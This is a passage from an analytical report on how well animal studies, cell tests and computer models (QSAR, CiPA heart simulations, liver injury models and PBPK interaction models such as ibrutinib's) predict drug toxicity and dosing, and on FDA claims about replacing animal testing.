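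Phase 1 results are also an imperfect standard for judging animal tests. Most volunteers take a drug for days or weeks, so a harm that takes months to develop would count as absent. Doctors also choose doses well below the ones that hurt animals. If dogs suffer liver damage at a high dose and volunteers stay well on a low one, the dog result would be counted as a false alarm, even though it may have helped doctors choose a safe dose.

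### Benefit is harder to predict

Animal studies of whether a treatment works, such as Insilico's test of rentosertib in mice with scarred lungs, have a weaker record of predicting results in people than the safety studies do.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% reached human studies, 40% reached randomised trials and 5% were approved. The approval rate was 20% in cancer, based on only 15 treatments, and 1% in circulatory diseases, including stroke.

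Ineichen and colleagues based the 5% figure on treatments tested in animals, whatever the result, and included surgery, diets and behavioural therapies as well as drugs. People often misstate this. For example, *The 5% Problem*, a review of how other researchers have responded to the study, says the figure refers to treatments that "succeed" in animals. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first published animal study came after the first human one, so the animal result cannot have justified the human trial.

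The same paper also reports a much more favourable figure, an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and people. For each of 62 treatments, the researchers divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, then averaged the ratios. The figure is therefore not the share of treatments for which animals correctly predicted the outcome. Suppose that one treatment succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human studies, and another does the reverse. Their ratios, 0.5 and 2, average to 1 on the scale used for pooling, even though the animal results were misleading for both. The totals are easier to interpret. For these treatments, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials.

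The success rate of animal tests can depend heavily on which treatments are counted. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier attempts to measure agreement between animal and human results, describes 101 articles that announced promising treatments based on animal data. Researchers tried 16 of the treatments in clinical trials, and 12 had positive results. That is a success rate of 75% among the treatments tested in people, or 12% among all those announced.

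A newer review of rodent studies of sudden injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, finds little sign of improvement. About 20% of its 1,257 studies tested a treatment that later entered human trials. Of the 83 drugs with enough information to classify, only three were new drugs approved for the condition studied in the animals. Another 29 were approved for something else, as statins are, so counting every approved drug as a success would have made the rodent studies look much better.

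Some of these failures come from the design of the experiments rather than from differences between species. Researchers often test stroke drugs in young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19, according to Ineichen and colleagues. Many animal studies also lacked random assignment or blinding, which makes it easier for researchers to find the benefit they hope for. A computer model trained on these studies would inherit their faults.

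### The claim that 90% of drugs fail after passing animal tests

FDA prominently cites the drug failure rate in its case against animal testing. Its Year One report says that "over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals fail to receive FDA approval", mostly because of problems with "safety and/or efficacy" that emerge only in people. The number fits FDA's own success rates for the three trial phases, but FDA attributes both safety and efficacy failures to animal safety tests, which are designed to find only safety problems.

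*Why 90% of Clinical Drug Development Fails and How to Improve It?* (Sun et al., 2022) attributes 40–50% of failures to lack of benefit and about 30% to unmanageable toxicity. The rest have causes such as poor absorption or a company's commercial decisions. If 93 of 100 drugs fail, then 37 to 47 fail because they do not work well enough and about 28 because of toxicity.

Even among the 28, animal tests did not always miss the harm. The developer may have seen it in animals and reasonably gone ahead, hoping that a lower dose would help patients without causing it. Many cancer drugs enter trials with known, serious toxicity. Other failures come from harms that nobody saw in animals, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many.

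When drugs fail because they don't benefit people, that is evidence against animal models of disease and a good reason to develop better ways of choosing drugs, including computer models. It doesn't justify dropping the toxicity studies, which were never meant to show whether a drug works.

The figure also leaves out every drug that never reached people because it failed animal tests. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidates, 400 would be dangerous to people, 550 harmless but ineffective, and 50 safe and effective. The table compares what would happen with no animal safety tests and with perfect ones.

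| | No safety tests | Perfect safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drugs entering trials | 400 | 0 |
| Useless drugs entering trials | 550 | 550 |
| Good drugs entering trials | 50 | 50 |
| Share that fail | 95% | 92% |

The perfect tests keep 400 dangerous drugs from reaching volunteers, yet more than 90% of the drugs that pass them still fail. A high failure rate can therefore occur whether the safety tests are excellent or useless.

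Animal tests stop many drugs. Waring and colleagues (2015) studied 812 drug candidates from four large companies and found that toxicology was the leading reason for abandoning them before human trials. No one knows how many of those drugs would have harmed people, and some may have been good medicines.

### Good drugs lost to false alarms

In its 2025 roadmap, FDA suggested that aspirin might never have passed modern animal tests. High doses cause birth defects in rats, but doctors do not regard ordinary aspirin use as a major cause of birth defects in people. FDA's example holds only if any serious finding in an animal ends a drug's development, but reviewers compare the harmful dose with the dose people will take, and they can approve a drug with a warning about pregnancy. Ibuprofen and celecoxib act on the same family of enzymes as aspirin, and both got through animal testing. Aspirin's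 effects in animals also partly match its effects in people, since it causes stomach bleeding in both dogs and people.

Animal tests raised a false alarm about omeprazole, a treatment for ulcers and acid reflux. Its developer halted human trials in 1984 after rats developed stomach tumours during long-term, high-dose treatment. Researchers traced the tumours to a hormone that rises when the stomach stops making acid. Rats are unusually sensitive to this hormone. The trials resumed, and omeprazole became one of the world's most widely used drugs. A small company with less money or patience might have abandoned the drug.

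Nobody has a good estimate of how often animal tests lead companies to drop good drugs. In Monticello's data, 57% of the harms seen in animals did not appear in Phase 1, but the data covered only drugs that developers had decided to continue. To count the good drugs lost, researchers would have to test abandoned compounds in people. These losses also get less public attention than toxic drugs that reach volunteers. Replacing an animal test with a more specific method could bring patients medicines they would otherwise never get, even if it caught no more toxic drugs.

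### Can human cells predict the next TGN1412?

FDA says in the Year One report that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells "can now predict these dangerous immune reactions". The only paper it cites in its account of the case is Vessillier, Eastwood and colleagues (2015), *Cytokine release assays for the prediction of therapeutic mAb safety*. The paper's full title describes the whole-blood versions as "poorly predictive" for TGN1412.

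The paper supports FDA's claim for one version of the test. The researchers calculated how large a group they would need for a 90% chance of detecting the cytokine response. A group of four was enough when they separated white blood cells from the blood and fixed the antibody to a plastic surface. They needed 52 when they used whole blood, the most widely used version. Red blood cells seem to be part of the reason, since removing them restored the response to TGN1412.

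For another antibody, alemtuzumab, the order reversed, with the whole-blood test needing a group of eight and the separated-cell test needing 180. Alemtuzumab triggers cytokines by a different route, so the test that worked best for the first antibody worked badly for this one. A developer with a new kind of antibody may not know which route it will take, so running both tests would be wise.

Before the TGN1412 trial, TeGenero tested the drug on human white blood cells and saw no warning of harm. Perkins, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective of using in vitro models to understand immunotherapy-induced cytokine release syndrome*, describe how researchers later repeated similar tests with the antibody dissolved in the liquid around the cells, and again got no response. They got one when they dried the antibody onto plastic or added cells from the lining of blood vessels. The tests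 needed human cells exposed to the drug in the right way, and the researchers worked out how to do that after they knew what the drug did.

The improved tests have since proved useful. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that TGN1412 returned to human trials at a much lower dose, which researchers chose with the help of a human-cell test. FDA is right that these tests can reveal a danger that monkey tests cannot, though more precisely, a suitable combination of them can detect known kinds of cytokine reaction. Perkins and colleagues point out that many newer drugs act on targets that are found on solid tumours but missing from a blood sample, so developers have to adapt the tests again.

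Cytokine storms are also relatively easy to study in a dish, because the cells responsible circulate in the blood and react within hours. Damage that takes months to develop, or that depends on several organs acting together, is much harder to reproduce. In FDA's *Potential Approaches to Drive Future Integration of New Alternative Methods* (2024), a panel of outside advisers concluded that no existing set of non-animal tests covers the important hazards for every organ system, and that in most circumstances the new methods work best alongside the traditional ones.

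## How well do models predict toxicity?

Computer models predict some kinds of toxicity far better than others. They are most reliable at identifying impurities that damage DNA, and fairly good at predicting one dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. They do worse on liver injury. Developers have no validated model for predicting harm from long-term treatment or harm to embryos.

The ranking mostly reflects how many steps lie between the molecule and the harm. A chemical that damages DNA usually reacts with it directly, and chemists can often recognise the reactive part from the molecule's structure. A drug that disturbs the heart rhythm usually acts on a few well-studied channels in one type of cell. Liver injury can begin in several ways and often depends on the patient, while months of treatment can damage almost any organ through almost any mechanism. Good data also get scarcer in roughly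 the same order. Laboratories have run one standard test for DNA damage on many thousands of chemicals, but doctors know little about how most drugs affect human embryos.

### Impurities that damage DNA

Every drug contains traces of other chemicals, such as leftover ingredients and breakdown products. If one of them is a mutagen, a substance that causes changes in DNA, it could give patients cancer. Under the ICH guideline M7, companies can start checking for mutagens with QSAR predictions instead of a laboratory test.

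The laboratory test is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. Technicians expose the bacteria to the chemical and count the colonies that appear. A colony grows only if a new mutation has restored the lost ability, so extra colonies are a sign that the chemical causes mutations. Technicians also run the test with liver enzymes, usually from rats, because some chemicals cause mutations only after the liver has processed them.

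M7 calls for two kinds of QSAR model. One applies rules written by experts. A rule might flag an aromatic amine, a nitrogen group attached to a ring of carbon atoms, because liver enzymes can turn it into a fragment that binds to DNA. The other is statistical and flags pieces of structure that were more common among mutagens than non-mutagens in past Ames tests. Experts can write a rule for a reaction they understand even if few such chemicals have been tested, and the statistical model can detect patterns that no expert has noticed. A toxicologist can then review the results, which is most useful when the models' predictions differ or the molecule has a feature that neither model covers.

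If neither model raises a warning, the company can treat the chemical as an ordinary impurity without running an Ames test. If either does, the company can run the test, and a negative result overrides the prediction. Without a negative result, the company must normally keep the impurity to 1.5 micrograms a day in a drug that people take for life. M7 sets this limit to keep the theoretical added risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000.

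Individual models miss many mutagens. *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma et al., 2019) reports a test of 17 models from 12 developers on a Japanese collection of 12,140 chemicals that the models had not been trained on. The developers improved their models over three rounds of testing. By the end, most models caught more than half of the mutagens, and accuracy reached about 80%, close to the rate at which two laboratories agree on an Ames result. But only about one chemical in seven was a mutagen, so classifying every chemical as non-mutagenic would have been about 85% accurate.

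Using two models helps, but less than one might hope. If 150 of 1,000 impurities are mutagens and each model catches 60% of them, one model alone would miss 60. If the two models' mistakes were independent, only 24 mutagens would get past both. In practice the mistakes overlap, partly because developers build their models from many of the same published tests, so the actual number would be between 24 and 60.

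Expert review seems to remove many of the remaining errors. *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential of pharmaceutical impurities* (Dobo et al., 2012) surveyed eight drug companies. Impurities cleared by software alone were also negative in the Ames test 94% of the time, compared with 99% when experts had also interpreted the predictions. A company that ran the software without experienced toxicologists should therefore expect more errors than the 99% figure implies.

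If a mutagenic impurity is mistakenly cleared, companies can treat it as an ordinary impurity and often allow up to about a milligram a day before they have to justify it with safety data. That is more than 600 times the limit for a mutagen. Under M7's cautious assumptions, a lifetime at that dose could add a cancer risk of about 1 in 150. The usual risk is far lower, because most impurities are present in much smaller amounts and most patients take a drug for much less than a lifetime. Regulators still expect laboratory tests, and usually an animal test, for DNA damage from the drug itself, which patients take in far larger amounts than any impurity.

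*State of the industry* (Poppenborg, Webster and Carlsson, 2026) gives six examples of methods that regulators already rely on for a defined purpose. Only one, the M7 assessment, is a computer method. It's a success for modelling, but it replaces a test on bacteria, so it directly spares very few animals.

FDA's method for nitrosamines comes closer to replacing an animal study, because it provides a limit that a company would otherwise need animal cancer data to set. Nitrosamines are a family of impurities that includes some potent carcinogens, and their discovery in blood-pressure pills led to large recalls starting in 2018. M7's ordinary limit is too high for many of them, and few of those that form from drugs have been through a two-year cancer study in rats. Since 2023, FDA has let companies use a simple set of rules to assign a nitrosamine to one of five categories, with limits from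 26.5 to 1,500 nanograms a day. The rules score features of the nitrosamine's structure that make it easier or harder for the body to convert it into a form that damages DNA.

### A dangerous heart rhythm

Some drugs slow the electrical recovery of the heart muscle after each beat. This lengthens the QT interval, a stretch of the heart's electrical trace, and occasionally sets off *torsades de pointes*, a heart rhythm that can be fatal. Most of these drugs block hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells. International guidelines from 2005 recommend that developers test for hERG block in cells and for a longer QT interval in animals. These tests catch most of the dangerous drugs but also flag some safe ones. Verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects largely cancel out.

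The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a project that brought together regulators, companies and academics, set out to tell such drugs apart with a simulated heart cell. Laboratories first measure how strongly the drug blocks several channels. For a simple blocker, the fraction of a channel's current that remains is

1 / (1 + (C / IC50)^h)

Here C is the drug's concentration, IC50 is the concentration that blocks half the current, and h describes how steeply the block increases with concentration. If h is 1 and the concentration is three times the IC50, a quarter of the current remains. The modeller reduces each current accordingly in a set of equations for a human heart cell. These equations add up all the currents to calculate the cell's voltage over time. For hERG, CiPA's model also tracks how the drug binds to the channel and gets trapped inside it.

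The simulation produces a score called qNet, the net electric charge that six of the currents carry during one beat. A lower score means a higher risk. The modellers calculate qNet at one to four times the highest drug concentration expected in patients.

To build and test the method, a panel of experts sorted 28 drugs into three groups according to their known risk of torsades.

| Risk | 12 drugs for building the method | 16 drugs for testing it |
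|---|---|---|
| High | Bepridil, dofetilide, quinidine, sotalol | Azimilide, disopyramide, ibutilide, vandetanib |
| Intermediate | Chlorpromazine, cisapride, ondansetron, terfenadine | Astemizole, clarithromycin, clozapine, domperidone, droperidol, pimozide, risperidone |
| Low | Diltiazem, mexiletine, ranolazine, verapamil | Loratadine, metoprolol, nifedipine, nitrendipine, tamoxifen |

In *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Under the CiPA Initiative*, Li and colleagues (2019) fixed the model and the score before applying them to the 16 test drugs, so they could not adjust the method to fit the answers. The method met every performance target they had set in advance, on two separate sets of laboratory measurements. The two sets differed somewhat because the laboratories had worked under different conditions, so a developer with poor channel data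 could still get a misleading score from a good model.

Sixteen drugs is also a small sample. Even a method that classified all of them correctly could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 17%.

*Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models in Predicting Clinical Pro-Arrhythmic Cardiotoxicity* (Passini et al., 2017) simulated the effects of 62 drugs on 1,213 versions of a human heart cell, each with a slightly different balance of currents. The paper calls this an in silico drug trial, but it simulated single cells, not patients. The variation was useful because some cells tolerated a drug that badly disturbed others. For 55 of the 62 drugs (89%), abnormal electrical recovery in the simulated cells correctly predicted whether the drug was known to cause torsades.

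The claim that the model beats animal tests is less certain. The paper contrasts the model's 89% accuracy with about 75% in earlier animal studies, mainly on rabbit hearts, but the researchers compared their simulations with rabbit experiments for only some of the 62 drugs. With 62 drugs, a score of 89% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 78% and 94%. The model is probably at least as accurate as the rabbit hearts, and that would be enough to justify using it for this one question.

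The animal study that developers run before a first human trial also measures blood pressure and heart rate, usually in dogs or monkeys. The animals' bodies turn the drug into breakdown products that may also affect the heart. A simulated cell shows the effect of a breakdown product only if somebody has identified it and measured what it does to the channels.

*The promise of cardiomyocyte computational models for drug safety* (2025) describes CiPA as having "formally incorporated" computer modelling into cardiac safety assessment, but in practice regulators use the models more cautiously. Under FDA's online list, developers can use a suitably qualified model to assess the risk of torsades, but the list does not present it as a substitute for the whole animal study. The list does include a laboratory substitute for cancer drugs. If there is reason to worry about such a drug's effect on the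 QT interval, developers can use heart cells grown from human stem cells instead of the animal study they would otherwise run.

### Liver injury

Modellers have much less data on liver injury than on Ames test results. FDA's Liver Toxicity Knowledge Base collects data on drugs that have injured people's livers, and many research groups train models on lists that FDA scientists derived from such data. One widely used list, DILIrank, covers 1,036 drugs, but its compilers could not decide whether 254 of them cause liver injury. The Japanese collection of Ames results was about 12 times larger and came from a standard experiment.

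The labels are uncertain because they depend on doctors noticing and reporting injuries. Trials often miss rare injuries, so a new drug can look safe to a model's developers only because few people have taken it.

Machine-learning models that use only chemical structure have predicted toxicity with modest accuracy. In 2013, Chen and colleagues, a group led by FDA scientists, built one from 197 drugs. It was right about 70% of the time when tested on drugs held back from that set, and about 62% to 69% of the time on three outside collections. Some of the drop may be because the same drug can be labeled toxic in one collection but not in another.

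Models also predict toxicity less accurately for chemically new drugs. Researchers often divide their drugs at random into a training set and a test set. Two very similar statins may then end up in different sets, and the model can score well because of their similarity, which is a form of data leakage. A company with a new type of molecule has no similar drugs to train the model on. To test for this problem, Li, Tong and colleagues (2021) trained *DeepDILI* on drugs approved before 1997 and tested it on later ones. It classified roughly two-thirds of them correctly. For comparison, the FDA labels 60% of the 1,279 drugs on a larger list as harmful to the liver, so a model that always predicted harm would be right 60% of the time on that list.

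Models that predict toxicity from chemical structure alone also can't account for dose. A chemical that injures the liver at 500 milligrams a day may be harmless at 5 milligrams, but the model's prediction is the same for both.

Some of the best recent results come from models trained on experiments with human cells. *A large-scale human toxicogenomics resource for drug-induced liver injury prediction* (Bergen et al., 2025) describes an experiment that exposed human liver cells to 300 compounds at several concentrations and measured changes in gene activity. The researchers used the results to train a model called ToxPredictor. In a blind test, it identified 88% of the harmful drugs with no false positives. It also flagged fasiglifam, a diabetes drug that had passed its animal tests but whose maker abandoned it during Phase 3 trials because of liver injuries.

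A model of this kind has a better chance of predicting whether a new molecule is toxic, because different chemicals can trigger the same stress response in a cell. But the developer has to make the drug and run the experiment first, so the method is as much a cell test as a computer model. Its score is close to that of the liver chips Ewart and colleagues tested on 27 drugs in 2022, which identified 87% of the harmful drugs and raised no false alarms. Neither study was large enough to rule out false alarms.

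Cell data are also limited by the quality of the measurements. FDA's Year One report lists a November 2025 paper on liver chips as an achievement and describes it in a table as providing "validated technical protocols". Elsewhere, the report says the paper identified problems in measuring common signs of liver injury on the chips and suggested ways to solve them.

Mechanistic models are designed to calculate the injury itself. The best known is DILIsym, which simulates a drug's effects on liver cells, including damage to their energy supply, harmful oxidation and the build-up of bile acids. It then estimates how many cells die and how much ALT, an enzyme doctors measure as a sign of liver damage, leaks into the blood. Modellers repeat the simulation in a range of virtual patients. In 2022, Woodhead and colleagues used DILIsym to compare five migraine drugs that act on the same target. It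 predicted liver injury from telcagepant, which Merck had dropped after seeing raised liver enzymes in trials, and much less risk from the four newer drugs.

That result is encouraging because all five drugs act on the same target, so the model had to distinguish them by their side effects on liver cells. However, the modellers already knew that telcagepant was harmful. A prediction filed before the first human trial would have been better evidence. *Modernizing Preclinical Drug Development* credits mechanistic liver models with "critical insights", which is fair when a company is trying to understand a known problem. To replace an animal study, the models would have to identify harmful drugs reliably before anyone knew they were harmful.

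The hardest liver injuries to predict are *idiosyncratic*, meaning they affect a few patients while most people take the same dose safely. A well-studied example is liver injury from the antibiotic flucloxacillin. About 85% of the patients it injures carry an immune-system gene variant called HLA-B\*57:01. But only about one in 500 to 1,000 carriers who take the drug is injured, so predicting injury from the variant alone would be wrong for nearly every carrier. The other factors that determine who is injured are largely unknown.

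Neither a model of average liver cells nor a test in healthy rats or dogs can predict an immune attack that depends on the patient. The models' failure to predict these injuries is therefore a weak reason to prefer animal tests. It is a stronger reason to keep checking patients' liver enzymes during trials and after approval, whichever method the developer used beforehand. FDA notes in its list that laboratory liver models exist for predicting this kind of injury, but it does not offer any of them, or any computer model, as a replacement for an animal study.

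### Long-term harm and harm to an embryo

FDA acknowledged in April 2026 that no validated alternatives exist for chronic or developmental toxicity. Its list does little to reduce chronic studies for most new chemical drugs. For these drugs, FDA only points out that developers can measure drug levels in the animals already in those studies, so they don't need extra ones.

Part of the difficulty is that chronic studies are open-ended. Pathologists examine dozens of tissues and may find damage nobody thought to look for, as they did when omeprazole gave rats stomach tumours. A computer model predicts only the outcomes its makers included, so combining models of the heart, liver and kidney could still miss slow damage to the eye. Modellers would also need to know how organs affect one another over time, and Poppenborg and colleagues point out that current methods generally lack the hormones,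 immune responses and whole-body physiology involved.

Models might reduce the number of animals used in these studies even if they cannot replace the studies. In their 2024 report, advisers to the FDA mentioned "virtual control groups", which use records of earlier control animals in place of new ones. A toxicity study typically has three groups of animals on different doses and a control group that gets no drug. If all four groups are the same size and records can replace the whole control group, the study needs a quarter fewer animals. But animals from past studies may have differed in diet, breeding or the way technicians examined them, and a researcher could mistake such a difference for an effect of the drug.

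Harm to an embryo is also difficult to predict because it depends so much on timing. Thalidomide caused limb defects when women took it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so a model would have to represent the right tissue at the right stage of growth. The effect also varies by species. Rats and mice are largely resistant to thalidomide's effect on limbs, while rabbits and monkeys are not, so training a model on rodent results alone would be a mistake.

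FDA encourages developers to use alternative tests for embryo harm, such as tests on cells or on non-mammals like fish. To replace the animal studies, a developer needs several of these tests that together give at least as much confidence in human safety as the current approach. This is hard to show because few drugs have well-documented effects on human pregnancy that developers can use to check a new method.

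A developer can avoid an animal study more easily if other evidence suggests harm. For a biological drug, FDA may not ask for reproductive studies if a weight-of-evidence assessment indicates a danger to fertility or pregnancy. The drug can then carry a warning, and if the assessment was wrong, some women will avoid a medicine they could have taken safely. But if a model wrongly predicts that a drug is safe, children may be born with defects. Regulators can therefore reasonably accept a prediction of harm on weaker evidence than a prediction of safety.

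### How often does a model replace an animal study?

In the 15-year review of submissions by Dao and Sadrieh of FDA, about half of the new methods were computer methods, but nobody knows how often these replaced an animal study rather than adding to one. Poppenborg and colleagues point out that Dao and Sadrieh did not examine what question each method addressed, what it measured or what the developer concluded. Some of the computer predictions were probably routine checks on impurities, which would at most have replaced a test on bacteria.

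The review found that developers submitted relatively simple cell cultures more often than organ chips. They also included significantly more laboratory methods in applications to begin human trials than in applications to sell a drug. This could mean that developers mainly use these methods to support early trials, or that many of the drugs failed before anyone applied to sell them.

FDA's other two accounts of its experience are collections of cases. *FDA/CDER/OND Experience With New Approach Methodologies* (Yao et al., 2025) describes how particular tests became accepted alternatives to animal testing. FDA selected the 25 cases in its September 2026 database to demonstrate practical uses, so even if most were full replacements, that would be weak evidence about the thousands of submissions it did not select.

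Individual cases suggest that models usually add to the evidence. In one example from FDA's list, scientists used the structure of remdesivir, a COVID-19 antiviral, its chemical properties and the proteins it was likely to bind to predict whether it might harm the kidneys. FDA does not say that this prediction replaced an animal study. *An industry perspective on the FDA Modernization Act 2.0/3.0* (2025) recommends using alternative methods to supplement animal studies because these methods cannot yet fully replace them.

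Models are most likely to fully replace animal studies where those studies would be uninformative. Poppenborg and colleagues note that regulators accept new methods more readily if no animal species responds to the drug as people do. In those cases, even a mediocre model can improve on an animal study.

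## Where has modelling already taken the place of a study in people?

Regulators have let developers replace some small human studies with models since at least 2009. Developers use most of these models to work out doses, such as how much to give a patient who takes another medicine, how far apart to space infusions, or how much a child needs. In almost every case researchers had already studied the drug in people, and the model filled a gap between results they had measured. Simulated efficacy trials are meant to predict whether a treatment will work, which is much harder.

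### How one drug raises the level of another

The body clears many drugs mainly through CYP3A4, an enzyme in the liver and gut wall that breaks them down. If a patient also takes a drug that blocks the enzyme (an *inhibitor*), the first drug builds up and may become toxic. Developers cannot study every possible pair of drugs, so they test a few pairs and calculate the effects of the rest.

The calculation concerns *exposure*, the area under the curve of a drug's concentration in the blood over time. Exposure is inversely proportional to clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, so halving the clearance doubles the exposure. When an inhibitor blocks one route of elimination, exposure rises by a factor of

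1 / (fm/(1 + I/Ki) + 1 − fm)

Here fm is the fraction of the drug's clearance that normally goes through the blocked enzyme, I is the inhibitor's concentration at the enzyme, and Ki is the inhibition constant, roughly the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity. The expression under the 1 is the share of clearance that remains.

If fm is 0.9 and I is nine times Ki, the enzyme works at a tenth of its normal rate. The drug keeps 19% of its original clearance, 9% through the enzyme and 10% through other routes, so its exposure rises 5.3-fold. If fm is 0.99 instead, 10.9% of the clearance is left and exposure rises 9.2-fold. A small error in fm matters because the share of clearance through other routes, 1 − fm, is ten times smaller in the second case.

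Researchers get different values of fm for the same drug. *Progress in Prediction and Interpretation of Clinically Relevant Metabolic Drug-Drug Interactions* (Fowler, Morcos and colleagues, 2017) gives two estimates for repaglinide, a diabetes drug that the enzyme CYP2C8 breaks down. Blocking the enzyme completely would raise exposure at most 2.4-fold if fm is 0.59, but up to 5.9-fold if it is 0.83, the estimate from human data.

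Fowler's team at Roche faced this uncertainty with the company's cancer drug alectinib, which inhibits CYP2C8 in the laboratory. They simulated its effect on repaglinide with both values of fm, then repeated the simulations assuming that alectinib was up to 30 times more potent than the laboratory had measured. Exposure to repaglinide rose by more than 25% only if alectinib was much more potent than measured and fm was 0.83, so the conclusion hardly depended on which value of fm was right. FDA accepted the simulations in place of a human study, and the label says that no meaningful interaction is expected.

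Other modellers have skipped this check. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Assess Antiretroviral–BTK Inhibitor Interactions* proposes cancer drug doses for people taking HIV medicines. It names the enzyme's share of drug clearance as a source of uncertainty, but its modellers did not test how much a different share would change the doses.

The formula also leaves out a lot. It treats the inhibitor's concentration as constant, although the concentration rises and falls after each dose, and it ignores the gut wall. A PBPK model handles both by working through the following steps:

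1. It calculates how fast the swallowed drug dissolves and enters the gut wall, where enzymes destroy some of it.
2. It sends the rest through the liver, which destroys more, and then around the other organs.
3. It runs a second set of equations for the inhibitor, which give the inhibitor's concentration in the gut wall and liver at each moment.
4. It slows the enzyme at each moment to match that concentration.
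5. It compares the drug's exposure with and without the inhibitor, usually in many virtual patients.

Breakdown in the gut and on the first pass through the liver can greatly affect how much one drug raises exposure to another. Fowler and colleagues cite a study in which ketoconazole, an antifungal that strongly inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, raised exposure to the sedative alprazolam 2.6-fold and to midazolam, a related sedative, 17-fold. CYP3A4 breaks down both sedatives, but it destroys much of a midazolam dose before the drug reaches the general circulation.

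### Ibrutinib: predictions and later measurements

Ibrutinib treats several blood cancers, and its interactions with other drugs are unusually large because the body normally destroys about 97% of a dose taken on an empty stomach before it reaches the bloodstream. *Innovative Approaches to Optimize Clinical Transporter Drug–Drug Interaction Studies* reports that 24 claims on its label came from modelling instead of clinical studies. Many patients need this advice. *Ibrutinib dose modifications in the management of CLL* reports that 21 of 118 patients at the Mayo Clinic were taking a drug with a moderate or strong effect on the enzyme that breaks down ibrutinib when they were about to start treatment.

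FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology and Biopharmaceutics Review(s)*, completed in November 2013, describes how the developer built the model from laboratory measurements and from studies of people taking ibrutinib without an interacting drug. The developer then checked the model against two human interaction studies that had not been used to build it. In one, 18 healthy volunteers took ibrutinib alone and later took a third of that dose with ketoconazole. Adjusted for dose, their exposure to ibrutinib was 24 times higher with ketoconazole. The other study used rifampin, an antibiotic that makes the body produce more of the enzyme, and exposure fell to 8% of normal. The model predicted both results well, so FDA let the developer use it for drugs that nobody had tested with ibrutinib.

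The ketoconazole study was useful because it narrowed down fm, the share of the drug's clearance that the enzyme handles. Under the simple formula, a 24-fold rise is possible only if fm is at least 1 − 1/24, or about 96%. Tests on human liver material also gave 96%. The gut complicates this inference, but once fm is known from a study with a strong inhibitor, the main unknown for a weaker inhibitor is how much of the enzyme it blocks.

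For moderate inhibitors, the model predicted a 5.5- to 8.6-fold rise. FDA therefore advised patients who had to take one to cut their ibrutinib from 560 milligrams a day to 140. If the prediction was right, 140 milligrams would act like 770 to 1,200 milligrams taken alone. FDA considered this acceptable because patients in one of the main trials had taken 840 milligrams a day, although the top of the predicted range was well above that.

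Researchers later gave patients ibrutinib with erythromycin, an antibiotic that moderately inhibits the enzyme. The 2022 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, reports the result and a completed study of patients with liver disease.

| | Model's prediction for exposure | Measured in people |
|---|---|---|
| With ketoconazole | 27-fold rise | 24- to 30-fold rise, depending on the method of averaging |
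| With rifampin | Fall to 8% | Fall to 8% |
| With erythromycin | 7-fold rise | 3-fold rise |
| Mild liver impairment | 4.7-fold rise | 2.7-fold rise |
| Moderate liver impairment | 14-fold rise | 8.2-fold rise |
| Severe liver impairment | 21-fold rise | 9.8-fold rise |

The model predicted more than twice the effect that erythromycin actually had. One likely reason is that erythromycin gradually disables the enzyme, whereas ketoconazole only blocks it temporarily. Fowler and colleagues say modellers still have trouble converting laboratory measurements of this gradual disabling into effects in people. The patients in the later study also seem to have taken their medicines with food, which changes how much ibrutinib the gut and liver break down.

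The error probably did little harm. A patient who followed the original advice and took 140 milligrams with erythromycin would have had about the same exposure as someone taking 420 milligrams alone, which is three-quarters of the usual dose. FDA's reviewers had found that about 175 milligrams was enough to block the drug's target fully. The label now recommends 280 milligrams with a moderate inhibitor. For a drug with a narrower range of safe and effective doses, an error of this size could have made the treatment ineffective or toxic.

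The model did worst on liver disease, which was outside the conditions the developer had checked it on. Liver disease lowers enzyme levels, alters blood flow and reduces the protein that binds drugs in the blood, and the modeller has to estimate all of these changes. In 2013, FDA already had early results from three patients with moderate impairment, whose exposure to the drug was about 6 times normal. The model had predicted 14 times. FDA refused to base any dosing advice on this part of the model, told doctors to avoid the drug in such patients, and required the developer to finish the study.

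Some of the label's advice still comes from simulation. For posaconazole, another antifungal, the 2022 label gives a simulated 3- to 10-fold rise. *Risk stratification of ibrutinib toxicity co-administered with triazole antifungals* reports measured rises of 9.5- to 10.3-fold, at the top of that range. With a tenfold rise, the lowest dose the label recommends with posaconazole, 70 milligrams, would give the same exposure as 700 milligrams taken alone, which is a quarter more than the highest standard dose.

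Developers have used the same approach for other drugs. According to *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling to assess metabolic drug–drug interaction risks*, simulations informed the label of the bone marrow cancer drug fedratinib, which tells patients to halve the dose if they take a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. For eliglustat, a treatment for Gaucher disease, the model covered a group in whom the developer had not tested the drug with an inhibitor. Most people clear eliglustat mainly through the enzyme CYP2D6, but people in this group are born without a working version and depend on CYP3A4. The model predicted that the CYP3A4 inhibitor ketoconazole would raise their exposure 6.2-fold, compared with the 4-fold rise that researchers had measured in other people. FDA accepted this prediction as grounds for warning that this group should never combine the two drugs.

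### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab is a PD-1 antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Patients originally received an infusion every three weeks. The drug's maker, Merck, wanted to offer double the dose, 400 milligrams, every six weeks, which would halve the number of hospital visits. Companies normally support a new schedule with a trial comparing it with the old one, but Merck submitted a model instead.

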